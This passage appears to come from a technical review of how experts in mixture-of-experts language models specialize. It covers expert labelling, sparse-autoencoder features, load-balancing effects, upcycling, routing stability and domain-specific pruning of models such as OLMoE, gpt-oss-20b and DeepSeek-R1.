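The labels fell into four broad roles, which Herbst and colleagues illustrate with these experts.

| Role | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Building words | OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | Continues chemical terms after pieces such as "amine" |
| Grammar | ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | Promotes likely continuations after "and" and "or" |
| Subject knowledge | OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | Promotes words such as "inventor" in patents and legal text |
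| Formatting | OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Promotes closing brackets in LaTeX |

They describe a progression from building words in early layers to grammar, then subject knowledge, and finally formatting. The order is only approximate, since the example of subject knowledge comes from layer 4 of 16 in OLMoE. Some experts have labels much narrower than a subject. One in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

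To check the pattern quantitatively, Herbst and colleagues used their measure of how much each expert differs from its layer's average, which runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens, and scored the tokens each expert received separately from those its output promoted.

| OLMoE expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
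|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Game mechanics (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens rose sharply and were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts perform precise tasks and do not represent broad domains. But splitting clusters into smaller ones cannot lower this kind of score, so even an expert specialized in medicine would probably score higher with finer clusters. The size of the gap is hard to interpret without known domain experts for comparison.

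The LaTeX expert's score for received tokens is surprisingly low. An expert would score about 0.065 if 12 percent of its tokens came from clusters found nowhere else in the layer and the rest matched the layer's average. Herbst and colleagues say that the LaTeX expert receives all kinds of tokens. Some of those may be ordinary letters and commas inside formulas, but the label doesn't describe what the expert does with the rest.

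### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues start from fine-grained categories they call micro-domains, such as anatomy, diseases or a particular grammatical construction. Their domain specialization hypothesis is that an expert handles related micro-domains that form a subject such as medicine. They favour the superposed specialization hypothesis, that an expert handles unrelated micro-domains.

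Text contains far more micro-domains than a layer has experts, so some micro-domains must share an expert. This is compatible with both hypotheses, because the micro-domains that share an expert could still be related. A micro-domain could also have its own set of experts without having its own expert, since OLMoE can choose more than four billion different sets of eight experts in a layer.

Under the interference argument, the micro-domains should be unrelated because an expert could then reuse its neurons for features that are rarely active together and apply a different transformation to each. The argument leaves out a possible benefit of grouping related inputs. They may need the same computation, and the expert could learn it once. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group inputs by the transformation they need, but leave this for future work.

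Load balancing, like interference, could lead each expert to serve many subjects. Most tokens in a single document belong to one broad subject. If training balances the load over a small number of documents, the router has to spread each subject across all the experts, so every expert handles many subjects. This argument is weaker when the balancing penalty is computed over more text. OLMoE's full training batches contain about 4 million tokens, enough to cover many subjects.

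### Finding the features that drive routing

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues needed to identify fine-grained features in the hidden states. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a hidden state $x$ from a small number of active features chosen from a large set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_f z_f \, d_f$$

Each feature $f$ has a fixed direction $d_f$ and a strength $z_f$, which is zero for most features. The vector $b$ is constant. The autoencoders for OLMoE had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. Those for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 features, with 64 or 128 active.

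This form suits a linear router. Ignoring the attention step and rescaling that come between the autoencoder's input and the router, an expert's score becomes a sum with one term for each active feature:

$$w_i \cdot x \approx w_i \cdot b + \sum_f z_f \,(w_i \cdot d_f)$$

A feature for LaTeX formulas might raise an expert's score by 2, while a feature for informal conversation lowers it by 1. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the features predicted routing with an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for token identity. In layer 11 of OLMoE, the figures were 0.74 and 0.56, so token identity alone predicted a good deal of that model's routing.

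Keeping only the strongest active feature on each token reduced the score in gpt-oss-20b from 0.73 to about 0.19. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that experts serve several unrelated concepts. But an expert specialized in medicine would also need many features to recognize medical text, so the result shows that routing uses a lot of information, not that the information is unrelated.

### Counting an expert's topics

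A more direct test is whether the features that predict an expert's selection belong to the same topic. Lasy and colleagues estimated how much each feature moved an expert's score above or below the selection threshold. They favoured features whose positive effect was larger on tokens sent to the expert than on other tokens, and assigned each feature to at most one expert. They then had a language model describe each expert's top 20 features, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

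An expert with one coherent domain should have all 20 features in a single cluster. If the features fell at random into 50 clusters of equal size, they would occupy about 17:

$$50 \left( 1 - \left( \frac{49}{50} \right)^{20} \right) \approx 16.6$$

The actual averages were 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert's features are somewhat more related than a random collection but cover many separate topics.

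Both reference points are only rough. Clusters of unequal size would lower the random figure. If five clusters held 60 percent of the features and the other 45 shared the rest evenly, random assignment would give about 12, close to the observed values. An average of 11 might then reflect no coherence. The figure of 1 for a domain expert is also too strict, because the 50 clusters have to cover everything from punctuation to politics, and a subject as broad as medicine could easily span several of them.

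Assigning each feature to only one expert probably raises the count. OLMoE sends each token to eight experts. Suppose the same eight processed all medical text, and 40 medical features predicted their selection. Each expert would then be assigned five of these features on average, and the other 15 in its top 20 would be non-medical. The experts would look mixed even if they mainly processed medical text. The count also treats all 20 features equally, although one might account for most of an expert's tokens and another for very few.

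These problems weaken the number more than the general conclusion. Lasy and colleagues chose expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b at random. The router selects it for things that no ordinary subject covers together: words about injuries, such as "bruised", code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

The clusters still don't rule out that an expert performs a narrow task, because they group features by topic. An expert that closes brackets in formulas, computer code and legal citations would appear in several clusters while doing the same thing in each.

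Lasy and colleagues looked directly for specialization by broad domain, repeating Mixtral's analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens. A few of the randomly selected experts strongly preferred code from GitHub or papers from arXiv, but most preference ratios were at or slightly below 1. If each of the 16 parts of The Pile had dedicated experts, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be far above 1. The observed ratios rule out a clean division by source, but mixed experts could still moderately prefer a domain. The finding that neurons important for a domain are spread over many experts is consistent with this.

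### How well the descriptions predict routing

Lasy and colleagues turned each expert's features into a written description, using 45 features this time because longer lists gave better predictions. A second language model then used the description in the routing test where lists of frequent tokens had scored poorly.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
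| Label by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description based on features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The score of 0.49 clearly improves on token statistics, but the descriptions still leave much of the routing unexplained. About half of the "yes" predictions for gpt-oss-20b were wrong.

The comparison with labels is uneven because Herbst and colleagues prompted for one hypothesis of at most 12 words, while a description of 45 features can list many separate uses. In OLMoE, 19 percent of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero. But length does not explain the whole difference. Lasy and colleagues also had a language model write longer descriptions from passages in which the expert was active, without grouping the passages by feature, and these descriptions scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. Features therefore helped to find uses that a general reading of the passages missed.

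Some of the short labels combine unrelated uses, even though the prompt asked for a single one. One OLMoE expert's label refers to terminology in "biological, chemical, and luxury contexts". An ERNIE expert's label combines parts of taxonomic names with the word "created" in Wikipedia metadata. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that some superposition probably remains and do not claim that every expert has exactly one function. An expert could perform several narrow tasks, so the two groups' positions are closer than their headline claims suggest.

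### What the strongest examples miss

A hypothetical expert closes brackets in LaTeX but is also active in legal citations. Of the 10,000 snippets where it is active, 2,000 contain LaTeX and 8,000 contain citations, and its updates are about twice as large in LaTeX. The 40 snippets with the largest updates would all come from LaTeX formulas. The label "closes LaTeX brackets" could then get a perfect score on its test, because the test snippets come from the same 40. But the label would fit only 20 percent of snippets drawn at random from all 10,000, and its F1 in a balanced test would fall to 0.33, even with no false positives.

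Expert 5 in layer 11 of OLMoE was a similar case. The labelling model described it as completing abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 snippets it was shown contained "i.e.". The expert was also active at the start of words such as "jungle" and "Answers", in file paths and in web addresses. The label scored only 0.46 because the test snippets happened to include several of these other uses. If all 40 snippets had contained "i.e.", the test would have missed the other uses.

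Researchers found the same problem in individual neurons. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron in an image model that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs. Methods that looked only at its strongest activations missed the dogs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the dataset. One neuron in BERT, an older language model from Google, seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset but to sentences that begin with a date in another. On average, each neuron they examined showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

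Bolukbasi and colleagues also found shared patterns in the sentences that most strongly activate random directions in BERT. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 82 percent of random directions, 80 percent of neurons and only 14 percent of randomly chosen sets of sentences. A pattern in the sentences that most strongly activate a component is therefore weak evidence that the component is a natural unit. Labelling random groups of neurons taken from several experts would show how much the success of Herbst and colleagues' labels depends on the real boundaries between experts.

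### An experiment to separate the accounts

For the imagined expert, the accounts differ most clearly in what they imply about the computation inside it.

| Measurement | One narrow task | Unrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| Label from the strongest snippets | Closes LaTeX brackets | Closes LaTeX brackets |
| Effect on the output in legal citations | Also closes brackets | Promotes case names, courts or dates |
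| Neurons used in formulas and citations | Mostly the same | Mostly different |
| Switching off the neurons used in formulas | Also harms citations | Leaves citations largely intact |

The first row shows why better labels alone would not settle the question. An experiment would also need to sample tokens from each expert's whole range of use, including the many tokens on which its output is small. It would then group these tokens by feature and record which neurons contribute in each group and which tokens the expert promotes.

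The decisive test would be to switch off the neurons that matter most for one group and measure the damage to the other groups. Switching off equally active neurons elsewhere in the same expert would be a control. Gurnee and colleagues ran a simpler version in dense models. In their smallest model, switching off one neuron that responded to French raised the prediction error on French text by 8 percent and barely affected other text. In a model about 100 times larger, the increase was only 0.2 percent, so the test would probably have to switch off groups of neurons to produce a measurable effect.

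If impairing an expert's handling of formulas consistently impaired its handling of citations too, the expert would be performing the same operation on both, and clustering by topic would have made it look mixed. If each could be impaired separately, the expert would contain several functions that share a router score and a set of weights. The result could also differ between experts. Chemical word endings and closing brackets might each have a dedicated expert, while rarer features share the remaining capacity.

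## How training shapes what experts specialize in

Mixtral and OLMoE route the same text very differently, so part of the disagreement between studies comes from the models themselves. Proposed causes include how training balances load across experts, how many experts a layer has, which weights the experts start from and how early in training the routing settles. The evidence is strongest for load balancing, because two groups trained similar models with different balancing methods and compared their routing. Most of the other explanations come from comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

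### What a linear router can separate

Whatever the cause, it has to act through the hidden states or the router. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues work out how closely the two are tied. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the router's weight vectors $w_i$, so that $Wu$ lists every expert's score for the hidden state $u$. Their Proposition 1 limits how far apart the scores of two tokens $s$ and $t$ can be:

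$$\|W u_s - W u_t\| \le \|W\Pi\| \, \|\Pi (u_s - u_t)\| + \|W (I - \Pi)(u_s - u_t)\|$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in the hidden states and removes the others. The factor $\|W\Pi\|$ is the most the router can multiply a difference along the kept directions. If it is 2 and two hidden states differ by 0.1, their scores differ by at most 0.2, plus a remainder that is small when the removed directions hold little variation.

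A router must give similar scores to hidden states that are close together, but it may also give similar scores to distant ones. For example, if each hidden state were two numbers and the router ignored the second, it would score (1, 5) and (1, −5) identically. Wang and colleagues found both cases in the middle layers of five models, so they overstate the result when their abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use.

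Similar router scores can still lead to different experts, because top-$k$ routing has a sharp cut-off. When the researchers kept only 1,200 of the 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the highest-scoring expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40 percent of tokens. Small details of the hidden state therefore determine many of the lower-ranked selections.

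The link between hidden states and routing also holds for whole passages. Wang and colleagues compared 100 passages of web text with 100 of mathematics and found that passages with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs with one passage from each collection tended to have less similar hidden states. A model can therefore develop domain preferences because text from one domain produces similar hidden states. But the proposition applies to every linear router, so it cannot explain why one model develops stronger preferences than another. That difference depends on how training changes the hidden states and which directions the router learns to use.

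Context changes a word's hidden state, and therefore which experts the word is routed to. For example, "apple" is routed differently in everyday text and programming text. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in gpt-oss-20b when they placed a six-token sentence in an everyday context and a medical one. One word and one sentence are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

### Routes that are hard to interpret

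Routes remain hard to interpret even when they are traced back to hidden states. Wang and colleagues took 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and examined which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the routing, then compared these sets by Jaccard overlap. When different models solved the same problem, the sets overlapped by about 60 percent, roughly as much as when one model solved different problems. The overlap was much higher between two attempts by the same model at the same problem.

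Routing therefore depended about as much on who wrote a solution as on which problem it solved. This is evidence against experts specializing in particular mathematical topics, but every solution was mathematical, so some experts could still specialize in mathematics as a whole. The 60 percent overlap also needs to be compared with chance. If covering 80 percent of the routing took three quarters of a layer's experts, two random sets of that size would also overlap by about 60 percent.

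Routing can also differ between text a model reads and text it writes. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts. As the model wrote its answer to the question, its routing diverged from the passage's. Wang and colleagues then restricted the last two layers to 12 of their 32 experts, the ones used most for a single handwritten paragraph. This raised prediction error by less than 10 percent on prompts but substantially on generated answers.

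They suspect the cause is gpt-oss's training to reason in a fixed format, since its answers begin in much the same way whatever the question. ERNIE, which lacks that training, showed no comparable effect, though the two models differ in other ways. A study that measures routing only on prompts could therefore miss specialization that appears once the model starts generating its answer.

### Balancing over a few documents or many

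How a load-balancing loss affects specialization depends on which tokens it counts together. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software computes the loss within a micro-batch, the few sequences that one device handles at a time. Those sequences often come from a single kind of text.

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects one per token, and four devices hold equal amounts of code, mathematics, fiction and law. The router could give each subject its own expert or spread every subject over all four experts. The table shows the loss in each case, leaving out the factor $\alpha$ and assuming the router gives its chosen expert a probability close to 1.

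| Arrangement | Expert shares in the code micro-batch | Loss within micro-batches | Loss over the global batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per subject | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 4 | 1 |
| Every subject spread evenly | 25% each | 1 | 1 |

Under micro-batch balancing, a dedicated code expert produces the highest possible balancing loss, even though all four experts do equal work overall. Under global balancing, the loss is the same with or without a code expert, so training can produce one but the balancing loss doesn't encourage it.

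Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, express this indifference mathematically. They measure how much routing varies from token to token, and split the total into variation between domains and variation within them:

$$D_{\text{total}} = D_{\text{between}} + D_{\text{within}}$$

Both arrangements in the table have a total of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. That total lies entirely between domains when there is one expert per subject, and entirely within domains when the spread is even. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary load balancing does not determine the split. This holds for a global batch, but in micro-batches drawn from one domain, the loss favours variation within domains.

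Qiu and colleagues trained models of 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters, varying how many sequences the load-balancing loss counted together. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 in code, mathematics or English literature, whereas with global balancing many experts exceeded 0.20 on mathematics. Random selection would give each expert a frequency of about 0.06 in the smallest model, which selects 4 of 64 experts. Chinese law, Chinese literature and Chinese instruction data shared many of their most frequently selected experts, almost none of which were among the most frequently selected for code.

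Global balancing improved predictions too. These are the perplexities of the smallest model after training on 120 billion tokens, where lower is better.

| Tokens that the loss counts together | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| A micro-batch of 4 sequences | 8.167 |
| 32 sequences | 8.062 |
| The global batch of 512 sequences | 8.038 |
| Random tokens from the global batch, as many as in a micro-batch | 8.041 |

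The last row is a control for sample size. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of how often the router uses each expert, which could have helped by itself. But the random sample had no more tokens than a micro-batch and did almost as well as the full global batch, so the gain comes from the diversity of the text. Reducing the micro-batch loss to an eighth of its strength barely helped, with a perplexity of 8.159. Qiu and colleagues report only performance for the random sample, so it is reasonable to infer that diversity also drives the change in specialization, but they did not measure this.

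The selection frequencies reported by Qiu and colleagues also don't show whether the new specialists follow subject or vocabulary. An expert for brackets and an expert for programming would both be overloaded in a micro-batch of code, and global balancing permits both. An expert for "the" is easier to balance, whether within micro-batches or globally, because the word is common in most English text. This may help explain why early studies found experts for articles and punctuation but almost none for subjects. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly analysed selection frequencies and did not validate the specialization more rigorously.

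Global balancing made each training step of the largest model about 6 percent slower, mostly because individual devices no longer had evenly loaded experts. Adding a very weak micro-batch loss recovered more than half of the lost speed and raised perplexity slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795.

### How balancing could hide a domain from the router

Wang and colleagues give a possible mathematical explanation for these results. They write each hidden state in a batch as $u_t = \mu + \xi_t$, where $\mu$ is what all the tokens share and $\xi_t$ is what distinguishes one token from the rest and averages to zero. When the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and the average probability of expert $i$ over the batch is about

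$$\bar p_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big(1 + w_i \cdot \mu - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot \mu\Big)$$

The experts have the same average score only if $w_i \cdot \mu$ is the same for all of them. In that case, $\mu$ raises or lowers every score equally, which changes neither the probabilities nor the ranking. According to the paper's Proposition 2, a router trained for balance learns to ignore $\mu$ in this way.

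In a micro-batch of code, $\mu$ would include the features that mark the text as code, so balancing would train the router not to use them. In a global batch, only some tokens are code, so those features would mostly belong to $\xi_t$ and could still influence routing.

The proof assumes a simplified loss and a router trained only for balance, so Wang and colleagues expect only a partial effect in practice. They looked for it in existing models rather than training their own. The routers of gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, both trained with a balancing loss, respond weakly to the direction that the hidden states in a passage share. Moonlight has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V2-Lite but was trained without a balancing loss, and its router does not show this weak response. However, its developers also used a different optimizer, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of balancing.

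### DeepSeek's comparison of balancing methods

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares routing in two models of 16 billion parameters. One was trained with a loss that balanced the load across experts within each sequence. The other instead adjusted a bias for each expert according to its load over the whole training batch. On three domains of The Pile, experts in the second model showed stronger domain preferences across all layers.

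This result could come from the biases or from balancing over more text. An experiment with smaller models separates the two, but only in their effects on performance.

| Balancing method | Validation loss, 1 billion parameters | Validation loss, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss within each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Biases adjusted over the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Loss over the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

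The two batch-wide methods performed equally well. Qiu and colleagues also found that biases did not help when training adjusted them by micro-batch, which gave a perplexity of 8.521, compared with 8.080 when it adjusted them over the global batch. The amount of text each adjustment covers therefore seems to matter more than the method.

DeepSeek-V3's training used biases along with a very weak balancing loss, applied within each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points this out to correct the common description of the model as having no balancing loss.

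### Removing the loss or adding a reward

When Muennighoff and colleagues removed the load-balancing loss altogether, the experts did not become specialists. The first layer initially sent every token to one expert. It later began to use a second, while the others remained almost idle. The model also predicted text less well than one trained with the loss.

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and added a loss that rewards different domains for using different experts. They trained models of up to 15 billion parameters on English, Chinese and mathematical text, labelled either by those three sources or by 49 narrower topics. In the largest model, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 35.6 without the added loss to 36.3 with three labels and 36.7 with 49. Domain specialization therefore need not reduce performance. But because the loss trains the router to separate the labelled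 domains, the results do not show how far a model would separate them without it.

### More and smaller experts

Dai and colleagues argue that when a layer has 8 or 16 experts, each expert has to handle tokens that need very different knowledge. DeepSeekMoE therefore splits each expert into smaller ones and selects more of them for each token. It also adds shared experts.

Splitting experts into smaller ones greatly increases the number of combinations a router can select. A router that selects 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four and the router selects 8 of 64, the amount of computation stays the same, but the number of possible combinations rises to 4,426,165,368. The router may not use all of them, and those it uses could divide the work by vocabulary or by subject.

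Among models with 2 billion parameters, DeepSeekMoE had a loss of 1.808 on The Pile, compared with 1.867 for a conventional model that selected 2 of 16 experts. To test whether DeepSeekMoE's smaller experts were less redundant, Dai and colleagues disabled a share of each token's highest-scoring experts and let the router choose from the rest. They compared it with a model whose experts were 1.5 times the conventional size, because the two models had the same loss when no experts were disabled. DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more, which they interpret as a sign that its experts are harder to replace.

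The damage from disabling experts is better evidence of specialization than routing counts because it depends on what the experts compute. But it does not show that they specialize by domain, since an expert for closing brackets might be as hard to replace as one for chemistry. DeepSeekMoE also had a shared expert and the comparison model did not, so the difference in damage may not come only from splitting experts into smaller ones.

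Disabling the shared expert and selecting one more routed expert instead raised the loss from 1.808 to 2.414, nearly doubling perplexity from 6.1 to 11.2. The routed experts cannot replace the shared one. However, the shared expert had processed every token throughout training, so removing it would probably raise the loss greatly even if it had not made the other experts more specialized.

It is uncertain whether shared experts improve performance. Dai and colleagues found that adding a shared expert improved results on most benchmarks, while Muennighoff and colleagues found that it made results slightly worse. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a model that selected 4 of 32 experts with one that selected 3 of 31 and had one shared expert. This change reduced the number of possible expert combinations from 35,960 to 4,495.

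A model with few experts can still develop domain preferences. *ReMoE* (2024) compares two small models with eight experts per layer. The one with ordinary top-$k$ selection spread tokens from most domains almost evenly across its experts. The other instead used a function that sets negative scores to zero, so the number of active experts can vary from token to token. In a middle layer of that model, one expert received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and a much smaller share of other text. Much of the text from those three sources is LaTeX and code, so vocabulary may explain the preference. Still, having eight experts cannot by itself explain Mixtral's even spread of domains.

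### Starting from copies of one network

Upcycling, or building a mixture-of-experts model from a trained dense one, is the most common explanation for Mixtral's weak specialization. Outside reports suggest that its developers built it from their dense model Mistral 7B. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that experts may have limited room to diverge when they all start from the same well-trained weights.

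Xue and colleagues also point to the similarity of the experts, but add that a dense model has already learned to represent context by the time it receives a router. Its router would then be less likely to learn to route by token identity. Similar experts would leave little reason to choose one over another, whereas hidden states rich in context would lead to routing by context. Neighbouring tokens tend to share experts in Mixtral's middle layer, which fits the explanation based on context better.

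Muennighoff and colleagues ran an experiment that could have tested this. They upcycled a dense model already trained on 2 trillion tokens and trained an otherwise equivalent model from scratch. Both routed each token to 2 of 8 experts. The model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and moved ahead at around 600 billion. Adding noise to the copied weights, which should have helped the experts diverge, did not improve the upcycled model. But the researchers compared loss and benchmark scores, not routing. Measuring how each model routes different domains would test the explanation directly.

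Upcycling cannot be the only cause of flat domain profiles, because OpenMoE was trained from scratch and its profile is also flat. Upcycling might better explain why Mixtral's experts show weaker preferences for individual tokens. In OpenMoE, DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE, all trained from scratch, many tokens go mostly to a few experts.

Wang and colleagues blame insufficient training for OpenMoE's insensitivity to context, while Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, attribute the model's weak domain specialization to how its developers balanced the load among experts. Neither group retrained the model to test its explanation. DeepSeekMoE was trained on nearly twice as many tokens and still sent individual tokens to a few fixed experts, which is some evidence against Wang and colleagues' explanation.

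### Routes that settle early

Many routing choices settle very early in training. Muennighoff and colleagues compared the eight experts that OLMoE selected for a token at various points in training with the eight it selected at the end. Random selection would give an overlap of 12.5 percent. After 1 percent of training, or 20 billion tokens, the overlap had reached about 60 percent in the most settled layers, and after 40 percent of training it reached about 80 percent. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest.

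Even in the most settled layers, only about five of a token's eight final experts were in place near the start of training. The choice of the highest-scoring expert took longer to settle than the set of eight.

In OpenMoE, Xue and colleagues found that the tokens "ed" and "an" went to nearly the same experts at every checkpoint they examined. This remained true after they cut the share of code in the training data from about half to a fifth and changed the training task from a mixture that included filling in blanks to predicting the next token. They suggest that sending a token to an unfamiliar expert raises the prediction error, so training pushes the token back to its usual expert.

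If routes settle before a model has learned much about context, they are likely to follow token identity. Xue and colleagues therefore propose training a dense model on about a fifth of the data before upcycling it into a mixture-of-experts model, but they did not test this. OLMoE is a partial counterexample because some of its experts have strong domain preferences even though many of its routes settled early.

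Qiu and colleagues tested how much early training matters by changing the balancing method partway through. They trained their smallest model for 100,000 steps, computing the balancing loss over either 2 sequences (local) or 512 (global).

| Balancing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Local throughout | 7.383 |
| Local, then global from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| Local, then global from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
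| Local, then global from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| Global throughout | 7.199 |
| Global, then local from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

A model that switched to global balancing after step 10,000 used it for 90 percent of training but gained only 54 percent of the benefit. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to early fixing of the routes. But in the last row, switching to local balancing halfway through training removed almost the entire benefit, which they take as a sign that changes in expert selection can still do great harm at that stage. A router can therefore probably still change late in training if the pressure is strong enough. Early routes may last mainly because ordinary training puts little pressure on them to change.

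### Which causes have been tested

A training run can show that a design choice improves a model without showing that the choice changes what the experts specialize in, so the table lists the two kinds of evidence separately.

| Proposed cause | Who varied it in training | Did they compare routing by domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text used for balancing | Qiu and colleagues | Yes |
| Biases over a batch instead of a loss within each sequence | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Yes |
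| A reward for separating domains | Li and colleagues | Yes |
| Replacing top-$k$ selection | *ReMoE* | Yes, in a small model |
| Number and size of experts | Dai and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues | No, they compared performance and redundancy |
| Shared experts | Dai and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues | No, they compared performance |
| Upcycling | Muennighoff and colleagues | No, they compared performance |
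| Early fixing of routes | Qiu and colleagues, by switching the balancing method | No, they compared performance |
| Insufficient training | No one | No |

Mixtral and OLMoE differ in number of experts, reported starting point and training data, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributes to specialization. To separate the effects of upcycling and balancing, researchers could train two upcycled models and two from scratch, balancing one of each pair locally and the other globally. Comparing how these models route the same words in different domains would also show whether any new domain preferences reflect more than differences in vocabulary.

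## Whether experts can be removed or used on their own

A developer who wants a smaller coding model needs to know how well a model works without some of its experts. Researchers have tested this by deleting experts, training only some of them or overriding the router's choices, and their results seem to conflict. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly its full score in a chosen domain with half of its experts, but a standard 14-billion-parameter model lost more than half of its advantage over random guessing when only a quarter of its experts were kept.

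### Removing a domain's experts or keeping only those experts

In a removal test, researchers delete the experts that a model uses most for one domain and check whether performance drops only in that domain. Someone who wants a model without dangerous biological knowledge needs experts that pass this test. In a keeping test, researchers delete all the other experts and check whether the model still performs well in the domain, as it would need to for someone who wants a small coding model.

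Passing one test does not imply passing the other. Suppose a layer has four experts. Expert A handles common words in every kind of text, B and C have learned the same things about code, and D handles medicine.

| Set of experts | If the developer removes them | If the developer keeps only them |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Only code suffers | Code fails, because common words need A |
| A and B | Code and medicine both suffer | Code survives |

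Together, experts B and C pass the removal test but fail the keeping test, while A and B together fail the removal test but pass the keeping test. Expert B alone would fail both, because C can replace it when it is removed, and it cannot replace A when it is kept on its own. Real models probably have both shared and redundant experts, so researchers have to run the two tests separately.

### Removing a domain's experts from DeepSeek-R1

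The clearest removal test is in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which studied DeepSeek-R1, a model with 256 routed experts per layer. The researchers ranked each layer's experts by the total weight the router gave them, separately for mathematics, science and code. They removed the experts that were in the top 128 for one domain but not for the other two.

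| Experts removed | Mathematics score | Science score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Code only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Removing a domain's experts lowered that domain's score by 8 to 12 points and changed the other scores by less than 3. This is much better evidence that particular domains need particular experts than the result of masking the standing committee, because each domain serves as a control for the others. If deleting experts did general damage, removing the mathematics experts would have lowered the science and code scores too.

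The model kept most of its ability in each domain, so the removed experts hold only part of what the domain needs. The result also depends on how researchers identify a domain's experts. When Dong and colleagues ranked experts by a different score that also accounts for the size of each expert's output, removing a domain's experts lowered that domain's score by 1 point for code, 4 for mathematics and 13 for science. Dong and colleagues suggest that the domains' lists overlapped more under this score, leaving fewer experts to remove. As with any ablation, differences in vocabulary could explain some of the loss.

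### Training a model so that groups of experts can stand alone

Wang and colleagues designed EMO to pass the keeping test. During training, all the tokens in a document have to choose their experts from the same limited pool. If $p_t$ is the list of router probabilities for token $t$, and the document has $T$ tokens, the pool $\mathcal{D}$ consists of the $d$ experts with the highest average probability:

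$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The router then ignores every expert outside the pool and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1:

$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{D}, \qquad \hat p_t(i) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects one per token, and a document's pool contains only experts 1 and 2. A token with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 for the four experts would normally go to expert 3. With the pool, it goes to expert 2, whose probability rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

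The method needs no subject labels. It relies on most documents staying on one subject, and different documents can have different pools. The pool for a medical article has to handle commas and words like "the" as well as technical terms, so training encourages groups of experts that can process a whole text together.

The pool size varies randomly by document, from 8 experts to all the routed ones. In a smaller training run with pools fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6 percent on MMLU with 32 experts but 33.6 percent with all of them. With random pool sizes, the scores were 37.0 percent with 32 experts and 38.1 percent with all of them.

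EMO also needs global load balancing, since Wang and colleagues found that micro-batch balancing works against the pools and makes training unstable.

EMO and a standard model with the same architecture were trained on the same trillion tokens, followed by a final phase of 50 billion. Each model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion of them per token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert. To make a smaller model for a domain such as physics or law, the researchers ranked the experts by their average router probability on sample questions and kept the top ones in each layer.

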